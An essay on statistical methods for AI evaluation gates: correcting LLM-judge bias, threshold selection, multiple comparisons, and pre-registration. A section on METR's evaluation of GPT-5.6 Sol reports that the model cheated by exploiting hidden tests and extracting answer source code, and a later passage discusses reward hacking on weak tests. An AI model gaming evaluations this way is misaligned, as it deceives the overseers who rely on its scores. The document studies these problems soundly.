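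θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ).

The left-hand term is the average automatic verdict f over N unlabelled cases X̃ᵢ. The right-hand term is the average difference between the automatic verdict and the human verdict Y over n labelled cases Xᵢ, and it estimates the judge's bias. The 95% confidence interval is

θ̂ ± 1.96 √(σ²_{f−Y}/n + σ²_f/N),

where σ²_{f−Y} is the variance of the differences and σ²_f is the variance of the automatic verdicts.

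Suppose a judge model passes 78% of 5,000 explanations, and the company requires at least 75% to be good. People then check another 200 explanations from the same source and find that the judge wrongly passed 16 and wrongly blocked 4. The judge overstates the pass rate by (16 − 4)/200, or 6 points, so the corrected estimate is 72%, with an interval from about 67.5% to 76.5%. The judge's raw verdicts would have given a narrower interval, 77% to 79%, and made the explanations look safely above the requirement.

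The 200 human verdicts alone would also give an unbiased estimate, but with a margin of 6.2 points instead of the corrected estimate's 4.5. Getting the margin down to 4.5 points without the correction would take about 390 human verdicts. Angelopoulos and colleagues report similar savings in the natural sciences. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels with the correction and 449 without it. To detect a link between two properties of proteins, they needed 316 instead of 799. In each of their applications, treating the automatic predictions as correct produced an interval that missed the true value.

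A poor judge can make the original estimator less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this, at least in large samples, with a tuning weight, λ. In the formula given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), λ multiplies every automatic verdict. Setting λ to 0 removes the judge's influence, and setting it to 1 gives the original estimator. Any fixed value gives an unbiased estimate, so evaluators can choose λ for precision.

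Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)).

Here N is the total number of cases, including the labelled ones, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example, ρ² is about 0.55, so the 200 labels combined with the judge's verdicts are about as informative as 430 labels alone. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system under comparison and a ρ² of at least 0.4. If ρ² is below 0.2, the judge adds too little to be worth using.

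The correction is needed even when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations, uncorrected tests on rating scales produced the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call almost perfect. In one pass–fail case with a kappa of 0.81, the tests had a false positive rate of about 37% instead of the intended 5%. This is probably because even a small, consistent bias looks statistically significant when a judge makes little random error.

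The correction is valid only if people label a random sample and nobody has tuned the judge on that sample. Arawjo counts it as tuning even if someone informally changes the judge's prompt after reading the disagreements, because the judge then does better on the labelled cases than on the rest.

A team that uses two thresholds therefore can't treat its 150 borderline cases as the labelled sample, since it chose them for being difficult. It can instead estimate each group separately. Suppose reviewers find 90 good explanations in the band, audits show that 5% of the automatic passes are bad, and 10% of the automatic fails are good. The estimated number of good explanations is

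600 × 0.95 + 250 × 0.10 + 90 = 685,

or 68.5% of the batch.

Newer versions allow more flexible choices of what to label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) ranks models from human comparisons when earlier results influence which pair people compare next. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) uses a judge only where it is likely to be reliable. GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict where the two would agree.

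### Errors made with high confidence

Escalation depends on the judge being unsure when it is wrong. Li and colleagues found two kinds of case where this often fails. When Jev was at least 90% confident about a pair of answers, its errors would never have reached the stronger model. It was wrong on 1.5% of these pairs when the better answer was also the more elaborately written, and on 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate.

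The other was general prose with no reference text to check it against. Jev matched the human labels on 53.5% of 200 responses, little better than guessing, but its average confidence was 0.91. GPT-5.4 matched them on 56.0%, with an average confidence of 0.96. Jev was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so no confidence threshold could have helped pick out the verdicts a person needed to check.

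A random audit would quickly reveal the prose problem but could miss the misleadingly elaborate answers. If only one pair in 20 has such an answer, the overall rate of confident errors rises from 1.5% to 1.8%. The team should therefore audit a separate sample of each kind of case it has reason to suspect.

In interpretability, test passages that give away the answer can push a poor explanation's score above the upper threshold. An auditor can catch this by testing the explanation on new passages, but an audit does not replace a null baseline.

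### Changes after calibration

A threshold applies only to the judge and kind of case it was calibrated for. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared versions of judges from three model families and found that switching versions changed more verdicts than rerunning the same version, by 12, 14 and 35 percentage points. A team that updates its judge needs to recalibrate its thresholds, and any bias it measured for prediction-powered inference no longer applies.

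A provider may also update a judge without telling its users. If the pass rate then falls, the team may blame the system under test. To tell a change in the judge from a change in the system, *Who Drifted* (2026) has the judge regularly re-score *anchors*, a set of human-labeled cases. The anchors never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge.

Anchors can't detect a change in the incoming cases. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can come to agree less with people because users start to ask different things. Fresh random audits can detect this. Jung and colleagues tested a mild shift of this kind by calibrating their method on responses from one group of chatbots and evaluating another group on the same platform. The method still met its target more than 90% of the time.

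Larger differences between tasks have more effect on which threshold works. Li and colleagues' system stayed within half a point of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy without escalating any cases on one benchmark of ordinary preferences. To do the same on a benchmark of difficult problems in subjects such as maths and coding, it needed a threshold of 0.99 and escalated 90% of cases. A threshold they chose for a different fallback model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost 4.8 points on the difficult problems. Only 32 of the 96 pairs they had used to choose it were of that kind.

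### More cases than reviewers can read

A review queue is stable only if new work arrives more slowly than people can finish it. *Queue & AI* (2026) expresses this as λm < C, where λ is the number of cases that arrive per week, m is the average human time per case and C is the human time available per week. If the same people also deal with errors that escape review, m must include the time this takes.

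Suppose one reviewer has 20 hours a week and receives a batch of 1,000 explanations each week. With the original audit, a batch takes 17.5 hours. If the model changes and the band grows from 150 cases to 200, a batch takes 21.7 hours and the backlog grows every week. Even with the original band, sorting out 30 undetected bad explanations later, at ten minutes each, would add five hours and push the total past 20.

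When there are too many cases for the reviewers, spending three minutes on each instead of five makes the review worse. So does lowering the upper threshold until the band fits the staff, because that discards the calibration. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a fixed maximum load per reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause less important work or add reviewers. The framework also suggests tracking how long cases wait, how quickly reviewers approve them, and how many planted errors they catch. If approvals per hour rise while reviewers catch fewer planted errors, that would suggest they have started to rush.

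A limit on reviewers' workload is harder to maintain when anyone can submit work, as in peer review or patent applications. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes charging submitters in some form for the review capacity they use, but describes its model of that capacity as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

The rules also need to cover cases that nobody has read by the deadline. If these cases pass by default and the queue gets long enough, the whole band will pass automatically. So where false passes are the worse error, they should stay blocked until someone reads them.

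## Thresholds chosen after seeing the results

A team that calibrates a gate on labelled cases has to look at data before it sets the threshold. This is safe if the team then applies the gate to new cases, but not if it uses the same results both to set the threshold and to judge whether they pass.

Suppose the bug-fixing model solves 73 of the 100 bugs, two short of the threshold of 75. The engineers might try other thresholds and find that 72 separates good models from bad ones better on the results they have. They might keep the threshold but leave out a few tasks that ran out of time, or count successes differently. Or a manager might decide that 73 is good enough because the launch is next week.

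Only the manager changed the standard because the result was unwelcome. The engineers may sincerely believe they are improving the test, but tuning the threshold and choosing what to exclude both make a false pass more likely. Baygin and colleagues stress that results can be overly optimistic without misconduct. Once a team has used a score to choose between options, that score is no longer an independent measurement of the option they chose.

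A company that always accepts scores of 72, 73 or 74 has an effective threshold of 72, even if its written rule is 75. A model with a true success rate of 70% passes about 16% of the time with a threshold of 75 and about 38% with a threshold of 72.

### Many chances to pass

Tuning does its damage by giving a bad result extra chances. If a test wrongly passes a bad system 5% of the time, and a team runs k independent tests and accepts any pass, the chance of at least one false pass is

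1 − 0.95ᵏ.

This is 40% for ten tests and 64% for twenty. Statisticians call it the problem of *multiple comparisons*.

Thresholds of 0.80 and 0.81 sort nearly all cases the same way, so testing both raises the chance of a false positive, but by less than two independent tests would. Cancer researchers have measured how much trying many thresholds raises that chance. They often want to know whether a tumour marker, such as the level of some protein, predicts whether a patient's cancer will return. A common method is to split patients into high and low groups at every possible level of the marker, test each time whether the two groups fare differently, and report the level with the smallest p-value as the "optimal" cut-point.

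In *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*, Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994) warned against choosing a threshold after seeing the results. Altman (1998) restates the main figures in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*: when there is no effect, this method finds one about 40% of the time instead of 5%, and a reported p-value of 0.002 is equivalent to about 0.05.

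The false-positive rate rises with the number of cut-points researchers try. Hilsenbeck, Clark and McGuire (1992), in *Why do so many prognostic factors fail to pan out?*, simulated breast cancer patients whose marker had nothing to do with relapse. The best cut-point appeared statistically significant in about 25% of simulations when they tried ten, and in about 38% when they tried fifty. Ten and fifty independent tests would have given 40% and 92%. Trying fifty neighbouring cut-points therefore raised the false-positive rate about as much as running nine independent tests.

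Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher show the same problem in real data in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*. They studied 109 patients and a marker called S-phase fraction, the share of tumour cells that are copying their DNA. The best cut-point was 10.7%, with a p-value of 0.007. They then shuffled the marker values among the patients, which removes any real link to survival, and searched for the best cut-point again. They got a significant result in 44 of 100 shuffles.

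They corrected for the search with a formula that Schumacher had helped to develop:

p_cor = φ(z)(z − 1/z) log[(1 − ε)²/ε²] + 4φ(z)/z.

Here z is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the smallest p-value, φ(z) is the height of the curve at z, and ε is the share of patients excluded from the cut-point search at each end of the range. With p = 0.007 and ε = 0.1, z is about 2.70 and φ(z) about 0.0105, so the corrected p-value is 0.107 + 0.016 = 0.123, which leaves little evidence for the marker. With the correction, only 5 of the 100 shuffles were significant, the number expected by chance.

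The search also exaggerates the size of an effect. At the chosen cut-point, patients with high values seemed to have 2.37 times the risk of the others, with a 95% interval from 1.27 to 4.43. After correction, the estimate fell to 2.10 and the interval widened to 0.74 to 5.97, which includes 1, the value for no effect. In simulations with no real effect, the uncorrected 95% interval contained the true value only 59.5% of the time. Leeflang and colleagues (2008) found a similar bias in studies of diagnostic tests, where choosing the cut-point from the data makes a test look more accurate than it is, especially in small samples.

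Researchers have kept using the method despite these warnings. Altman found three examples in a quick look through a few issues of one journal. In one of them, correction raised the p-values for two markers from 0.0224 to 0.29 and from 0.0028 to 0.06. Much more recently, *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* deliberately applied the method to a gene whose activity had shown no association with survival when analysed as a continuous quantity. In one group of patients, the best cut-point gave p = 0.0041, or 0.094 after correction. In another group, the best cut-point fell elsewhere in the range, and high activity seemed to protect patients instead of harming them. A cut-point that marked a real boundary should not move this much between groups.

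If a team tries fifty thresholds for an interpretability score on 200 labelled explanations and reports the accuracy of the best one, that accuracy is too high, and the threshold may not work on the next batch.

### When there was only one analysis

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued that an analysis nobody ran still counts if the researchers would have chosen it had the data come out differently. Gelman and Loken called this "the garden of forking paths". Researchers sometimes reply that they did not search, because they ran only one analysis, but by this argument that is not enough.

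The bug-fixing model shows how this works. Suppose the engineers accept any score of 75 or more without question. If the score is between 71 and 74, they look through the failures for tasks to exclude, and half the time they find enough good reasons to bring the model up to the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 70% scores 75 or more about 16% of the time and between 71 and 74 about 30% of the time. Its chance of passing is therefore

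16% + ½ × 30% = 31%,

nearly double the rate the engineers think they have. In any one case they have calculated a single final score, and each exclusion may be reasonable taken alone. The error comes from the fact that a score of 78 would not have prompted them to look.

Choosing which quantities to measure can have the same effect. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) added columns of random noise to eight datasets and then kept the columns that best predicted the labels. Selecting columns using both test and training labels, rather than training labels alone, raised the models' AUC on the test cases by an average of 1.93 points (95% interval 0.63 to 3.39). An increase of two points is enough to move a system past a nearby threshold. Sharma puts threshold tuning in the same high-risk group, because it too can search over the test labels, but did not measure its effect.

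### Picking the best of twenty

Teams often have many candidates and want to know whether the best one is good enough. *ProxyGuard* (Mahato and Dhungana, 2026) studies this problem for substitute datasets, which researchers use when they cannot share the real data. A research group might generate twenty synthetic versions of a confidential table and look for one that others can use to develop a model that works on the real population. The same question arises when engineers try twenty prompts for a judge model or twenty sparse autoencoders.

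In the main simulation, each of the 20 candidates had to meet three requirements, each a limit on some average loss. Every candidate was invalid, so any pass was a false pass. Mahato and Dhungana ran 5,000 trials and compared several decision rules:

| Rule | Trials with a false pass |
|---|---|
| Pass a candidate if its observed losses are within the limits | 100% |
| Test each candidate separately at the 5% level | 44.0% |
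| Test each candidate, with a correction for testing 20 | 1.94% |

Comparing raw scores with the limits fails because a candidate right at a limit lands on the good side about half the time. If twenty such candidates vary independently, the chance that all of them look bad is about one in a million. In further simulations, the candidates shared a source of random noise, so they tended to look good or bad together, and raw thresholds gave a false pass in 70.3% of trials. Shared noise gives the search fewer independent chances to find a false pass, as with neighbouring cut-points.

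In a separate experiment, Mahato and Dhungana picked the candidate with the strongest evidence and tested it at the 5% level. They validated an invalid candidate in 43.46% of trials when they reused the data that had guided the choice, compared with 3.08% when they used *sealed* data, which had played no part in it. These figures are consistent, because twenty independent tests with a 3.08% error rate would produce at least one false pass about 47% of the time, and picking the candidate with the strongest evidence would select a false pass whenever there was one.

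Mahato and Dhungana designed these simulations, which have known answers, to be hard by making all the candidates bad. A team with mostly good candidates would make fewer false passes with any of the rules, but it would not know beforehand whether most of its candidates were good.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Choices about what to exclude can affect a result far more than sampling error does. In June, METR (2026) reported three results for the same set of runs in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours.

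The statistic is a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. A model attempts more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, six times each. METR then fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

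Before fitting the curve, METR looks for cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, METR's staff flag others by hand, and several people then check the flagged runs and decide how to score them. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. In some tasks, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

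METR's usual rule is to count such runs as failures. It also calculated what would happen under two other rules:

| Runs with cheating count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

A gate that blocked any model with a horizon above 24 hours would pass GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual rule, which gives 11.3 hours, but block it under the other two. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest figure would put it far ahead of both.

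The results differ so much because few tasks are long enough to show where a very capable model starts to fail. If the model cheats on several of those tasks, the scoring rule determines whether the curve drops within the range of task lengths tested or stays high to the end. If it stays high, METR has to extend the curve to lengths it has not tested. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

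Each rule has a fault. Counting cheating as failure can underrate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, although finding an exploit is a skill that matters for some risks. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and it biases the result if a model cheats mainly on tasks it cannot otherwise solve. For example, if a model succeeds honestly in 30 of 100 runs, fails honestly in 40 and cheats in 30, its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 43% if evaluators discard those runs. If the model would have failed every task it cheated on, 30% is the right figure and discarding the runs inflates it.

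METR reported all three time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote that none was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It could have followed its established rule and published only the 11.3-hour estimate, or chosen whichever figure suited its expectations and found a respectable argument for it. By early September it had not added the model to its public chart of time horizons, which fits its policy of publishing only estimates it can stand behind.

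METR still judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research and development. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

This was probably the best use of the evidence METR had, but a working test would have provided stronger evidence. The developer supplied the other scores, and arguing from the trend means assuming there was no sudden jump, which is one of the things an evaluation is supposed to detect. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, and cautions readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

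### Learning a threshold from data

A team can still use data to choose its thresholds. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, approved of cut-points that researchers specify without examining the data, such as those that divide patients into three groups of equal size. But a gate's threshold usually has to be based on data, because nobody can tell from first principles whether an explanation score of 0.75 or 0.85 is high enough.

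The simplest solution is to split the labelled cases. The team searches for a threshold on a calibration set, fixes it, and measures its error rate once on a separate test set. Hilsenbeck and colleagues simulated this and found that the false positive rate on the test set stayed at 5%, however many thresholds they had tried on the calibration set.

Using separate sets to choose and test the cut-point leaves fewer cases in each. When the marker had a modest real effect and there were fifty possible cut-points, the search gave a significant result 60% of the time, but the result was confirmed in the separate set less than 20% of the time. The gap reflects both the search's inflated error rate and the weaker test on half the data. Hilsenbeck and colleagues suggest putting fewer cases in the first set and more in the second, since a roughly placed cut-point may do less harm than a weak final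 test.

A team can also use all its cases for the search and make each test stricter. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so five thresholds with a total error of 5% get 1% each. This works even if the tests are related, but it is then stricter than necessary. For a marker with seven possible cut-points, Bonferroni requires p < 0.7%, while Hilsenbeck and colleagues calculated from their simulations that p < 1.2% would be enough for 250 patients. *Holm's method* is a slightly more lenient version. With five tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 1%, the next with 1.25%, the next with 1.67% and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is too large.

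*Learn then Test* (2021), by Angelopoulos, Bates and three colleagues, turns this idea into a general procedure for choosing settings such as thresholds. Suppose a team wants a threshold on an explanation score such that at most 10% of the explanations that pass are bad, and it accepts a 5% risk of getting this wrong. It begins by writing down a list of candidate thresholds. For each one, it assumes that the threshold is unacceptable, meaning that more than 10% of the explanations it passes are bad. It then uses labelled cases to calculate how surprising the data would be under that assumption. With 600 labelled explanations, the results might be:

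| Threshold | Explanations that pass | Bad ones among them | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 120 | 3 (2.5%) | 0.002 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 9 (4.5%) | 0.004 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 20 (6.7%) | 0.029 |
| 0.75 | 400 | 33 (8.3%) | 0.14 |
| 0.70 | 480 | 50 (10.4%) | 0.65 |

Each p-value is the probability of seeing the observed number of bad explanations or fewer if the true rate were exactly 10%. For the threshold of 0.90, for example, it is the probability of 3 or fewer bad explanations in 120 cases.

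The last step is to correct for the number of candidates and keep every threshold that survives. With the Bonferroni correction, the limit is 1%, so 0.90 and 0.85 survive. Holm's method keeps the same two, because the next p-value, 0.029, is above its third limit of 1.67%. With at least 95% probability, every surviving threshold meets the requirement. The team can therefore choose any of them, and would normally choose 0.85 because it passes more explanations. A team that looked only at the observed error rates would have chosen 0.75, where 8.3% seems safely below 10%, but the p-value of 0.14 means the evidence for that threshold is weak.

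The team can do better by fixing the order of the tests before seeing the data. It tests the strictest threshold first, at the full 5% level, then the next strictest, and stops at the first failure. In the example, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 pass and 0.75 fails, so the team can use 0.80 and pass 100 more explanations. The team needs no further correction. It can make a false pass only if it reaches the first unacceptable threshold and wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time. Jung and colleagues lower their confidence threshold in this way when deciding which of a judge's verdicts to accept.

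Mahato and Dhungana apply the same logic to datasets. For each candidate, their procedure computes one p-value per requirement and keeps the largest, so strong evidence on one requirement can't make up for weak evidence on another. It then applies Holm's method across the candidates.

The method can also return an empty list, leaving the team with no threshold it can defend with its current data. In one of Mahato and Dhungana's simulations, 8% of the records came from a high-loss group, and the corrected procedure validated none of the good candidates even with 1,000 records. More records might solve the problem, but lowering the requirement until a candidate passes would bring back the error that the correction removed.

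The guarantee also holds only if the engineers have not already used the labelled cases to tune the judge or choose which thresholds to list.

### When a fixed threshold is wrong

One objection to fixing a threshold in advance is that the test may turn out to be broken. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many problems whose tests rejected correct solutions, and a team that ignored such a finding would keep blocking good models. METR's usual rule gave a result of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR was right not to rely on it. A team that can never revise a rule will make avoidable errors, and people will find ways around the rule.

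The objection is sound, but a team that is free to revise its tests can find a fault in almost any test that gives a result it dislikes. Four conditions make it easier to tell whether a revision corrects a real fault or only excuses a bad result.

The reason for the change should not depend on the result. A team can check this by asking whether it would have made the same change if the result had gone the other way. For example, a missing file that makes a task impossible is a fault whichever model attempts it, whereas "the model nearly solved it" comes up as a reason only after a failure. The strongest check is to have someone who doesn't know the scores decide which tasks are faulty.

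The change should apply to every system that took the test. Suppose the company finds that four of its 100 bugs are impossible to fix and removes them. The new model's score rises from 73% to 76% (73 out of 96), and it passes. But an older model that the company rejected last month with 74% would now score 77% if it failed the same four. The company has to reconsider that rejection too, or admit that it changed the rule for one model. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method that had affected its time horizons. A correction like this is easier to trust because it concerns how METR calculates the figures, not how any one model performed.

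The team should report both the original result and the revised one. Readers can then see how much the verdict depends on the change, as they can with METR's three figures. Mahato and Dhungana give a small example of good practice. After looking at the results of their first planned simulation, they noticed that they had left out an obvious comparison, the raw share of candidates that pass. They added it and recorded the addition in a dated amendment, which notes that it changed none of their own method's results. (Writing the original plan down beforehand is what makes such a record possible.)

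If possible, the team should also test the revised rule on fresh data. The company could collect another 100 bugs, check them for the same fault, and run the model again with the threshold still at 75%. The original score of 73% and the revised 76% are both within one standard error of the threshold, so neither is strong evidence that the model is above or below it. If new data aren't available, the team should choose the interim verdict by considering whether a wrong pass or a wrong fail would do more harm. A revised pass may be enough to start a trial of a bug-fixing tool, but not to release a model that originally failed a hacking test.

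Fresh data do not make revisions free, because a team that revises its system or its rule after every failure and tests again is in effect rerunning the gate until it passes. Mahato and Dhungana describe a way to limit the total risk. In round t, the team tests at the level

αₜ = 6α/(π²t²),

which adds up to α over infinitely many rounds, so the total risk stays below α however many tests the team runs. With a total of 5%, the first test gets about 3%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%. Each new attempt therefore has to produce stronger evidence than the one before.

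## Pre-registration: how it is done and how far it helps

Mahato and Dhungana had a dated plan to check their late comparison against, so they could show that it changed none of their method's results. Pre-registration means deliberately making such a plan and storing it where nobody can change it unnoticed. Any later departure from the plan is a *deviation*, whether or not the team discloses it.

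Medical researchers adopted pre-registration first. ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of medical trials, opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries. Psychologists followed as they came to doubt their field's published findings. In a 2015 project that repeated many published experiments, 97% of the originals had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tells this history and argues that researchers should also pre-register behavioural experiments on AI models.

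### What to write down

A registration should settle every choice that someone could otherwise make after seeing the results. It starts with the claim and the decision that depends on it. The claim should be specific enough that the results could show it to be false, such as "fewer than 10% of the descriptions that pass the gate are wrong." "The autoencoder is interpretable" is too vague, because someone could defend it after almost any result.

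The document then identifies the system exactly. Vaccaro's template has researchers give the model's full version name, because "GPT-4" has referred to several different models. If they use the model through a provider's interface, they also give the date of access, since providers sometimes change a model without renaming it. The document should also include the prompts word for word and, if a judge model does the scoring, that model's version and prompt.

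A pre-registration needs to give the statistic's formula as well as its name. *Prevalence Determines Precision* measured how quickly the price of stock-market futures responds to economic announcements, by comparing the price move after five seconds with the move after a much longer time. On the same 335 events, one way of averaging this ratio gave 0.40 and another gave 0.10. The first calculates the ratio for each event before averaging, so events where the price hardly moved have a huge influence because their ratios divide by almost zero. A registered threshold of 0.30 without a formula would have allowed either verdict.

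The threshold can be a number or a rule for finding one. A rule needs a list of candidate values, the data for choosing among them and the error rate the team will accept. The pre-registration document also states how many cases the team will collect and when it will stop.

How a team counts awkward cases can decide a verdict, as METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. The team should therefore state in the document how it will treat refusals, crashed runs, unreadable answers and cases that reviewers mark as uncertain, and when it may rerun the test.

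If human reviewers are involved, the document specifies who they are, what they will see before they judge, and who may override a verdict and in which direction. It also specifies what will happen after each possible result, including an unclear one.

Finally, the team lists what it has already seen. Vaccaro asks researchers how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is often a normal part of designing a test, but the chosen prompt may be the one that happened to give the expected answer.

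Plans can include choices that depend on early data, as long as researchers set the rule for making them before they see the data. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers run a pilot and lengthen the context by 500 tokens if accuracy is below 20%, or switch to a prepared set of harder questions if it is above 90%.

### A specimen

Suppose a team has trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,000 features and wants to put its feature descriptions into a search tool for safety researchers. It could register the following:

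| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 10% of the descriptions that score at least 0.80 are wrong, and the scores reflect something the model learned in training |
| Decision | Whether those descriptions go into the search tool |
| Versions | Full version names or file fingerprints for the model, autoencoder, explainer and scorer, with all prompts attached |
| Already seen | Scores for 300 features, which the team used to choose the 0.80 threshold and one of 12 scorer prompts. The team excludes these features from the test |
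| Data | New web text, cut at random offsets, with 50 active and 50 inactive passages per feature |
| Statistic | Share of a feature's 100 passages that the scorer classifies correctly |
| Null baseline | The same pipeline on 20 copies of the model with random weights, each with its own autoencoder. The trained model's average score must beat all 20 |
| Human review | Two people separately judge 200 random descriptions that scored at least 0.80, without seeing the scores. A third settles disagreements |
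| Threshold | At most 12 wrong descriptions in the 200 |
| Exclusions | Features with fewer than 50 active passages. The team reports how many there are. An unreadable answer from the scorer counts as incorrect |
| Reruns | Only after a crash that produced no scores. The pipeline logs every start |
| Overrides | Either reviewer may block the release with a written reason. Nobody may turn a fail into a pass |
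| If both tests pass | Release the descriptions |
| If 13 to 20 are wrong | Review 400 new descriptions, once, and release if at most 28 are wrong |
| If more than 20 are wrong, or the baseline test fails | Do not release, and publish the result |

The limit of 12 comes from the binomial distribution. If 10% of the descriptions were wrong, a random 200 would include 12 or fewer wrong ones about 3.2% of the time. About 53% of the time there would be 13 to 20, and the team would review the second sample, which would pass 2.4% of the time. The total risk of passing the human review is therefore

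3.2% + 0.53 × 2.4% = 4.5%.

A set with only 5% wrong would pass the first review about 80% of the time and one of the two reviews about 99% of the time. The planned second sample therefore keeps many good sets from being rejected, at little risk.

These figures assume that the reviewers are always right. A careful team would add planted errors to the 200 and register how many the reviewers have to catch.

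### A date that is hard to change

The simplest way to prove when a plan existed is to deposit it with someone else. OSF Registries and AsPredicted, two free services, record the date and keep the text. If the plan contains secret test questions, a company can instead publish a *hash* of the file, a short string that a standard program computes from its contents. Changing a single character gives a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. When the company later releases the plan, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one.

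However, a company could publish hashes of ten plans and later reveal only the one that suits the results. To prevent this, it needs to number its hashes in public and eventually account for every one.

Many machine-learning teams keep their plans in Git, a program that stores versions of files. Each saved version, or *commit*, has a hash that depends on its contents and on the commit before it, so changing an old commit changes the hash of every later one. But the date on a commit comes from the user's computer, and someone could set the clock back or rebuild the whole history before publishing. The date is much harder to fake if someone outside the team holds a copy.

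Even a genuine pre-registration date doesn't prove that nobody saw the results before registering. Chrabot (2026), in *Task-Based Evaluation of Raw Radar Data Compression*, is unusually open about this. The study measures how far radar images can be compressed before an automatic detector stops finding the same objects. A compression method passes if the detector keeps at least 90% of its original detections and the number of false detections it adds is at most 10% of the original total.

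The first set of 12 tests ran in the background and saved each result as it finished. Chrabot committed the 90% rule at 00:41:58, when six results had been saved, and the 10% rule at 00:44:52, when all twelve had. The second commit message wrongly said there were no results yet. Chrabot has retracted that message and says that nobody opened the results until after 00:45. A notebook entry supports this, but the commit history can't confirm it. The paper calls the 10% rule an amendment declared before analysis and says sceptical readers should weigh it as such.

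The distinction matters because the study's central finding depends on the 10% rule. Readers can at least check how much the finding depends on the exact figure. On the main radar scene, lowering the 90% requirement to 85% does not change the result, but lowering the permitted false detections from 10% to 5% raises the lowest acceptable data rate from 7.62 to 10.85 bits per sample.

For a later part of the study, Chrabot fixed the rules for judging a trained compression model before any version of that model existed. There were no results to look at, so readers don't have to trust anyone's claim that they hadn't looked. Teams that build gates can often do the same by registering their rules before training ends or before reviewers start work. They can also choose the test cases with a random number that doesn't exist yet, such as next week's lottery result.

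### Three registered studies from 2026

Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, registered a rule for finding a threshold and a promise to report failure. The study is about maths problems in language models' training data. Some are copies of problems in well-known tests, which makes the models' test scores misleadingly high. One way to remove the copies is to compute how similar each training problem is to each test problem, then delete the training problems that score above a threshold.

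Before anyone labelled the data, Xin listed five thresholds from 0.80 to 0.98. Xin planned to use the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of flagged pairs in a calibration set were real copies, counting uncertain pairs as mistakes. The best threshold reached 21% and the worst 5%, so Xin reported that none met the target.

A team without that rule could easily have relaxed the target or looked for a more favorable dataset. On pairs that Xin had held back, the best threshold reached 78%, or 82% without the uncertain pairs. That is still below the target, but looks much closer to it.

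The rule covered only the similarity thresholds. Xin also tested a method in which a language model judges some of the doubtful pairs. On the calibration set, 95% of the pairs this method flagged were real copies excluding uncertain pairs, and 81% were if uncertain pairs counted as mistakes, so whether the method reaches 90% depends on how those pairs are counted. On the held-back set, the figures were 98% and 94%. The paper reports all four figures, but its abstract gives only the 98%. A registration should therefore also specify which figure will go in the summary.

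In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, the researchers had planned to claim that prices respond quickly to announcements if their statistic reached 0.30, and to make no such claim if it was 0.15 or less. On 415 announcements it was 0.068. They dropped the claim and wrote that they had been tempted to relax the threshold. (The rule as they report it has no entry for values between 0.15 and 0.30, where the temptation would probably have been stronger.)

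*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) labels each claim as confirmatory, exploratory or a check on the measuring tools. Developers often train coding models by rewarding programs that pass a set of tests, but some wrong programs pass when the tests are weak. Zhang trained copies of a small model on the same 250 tasks, rewarding some copies with the original tests (about three per task) and the others with about a hundred extra ones.

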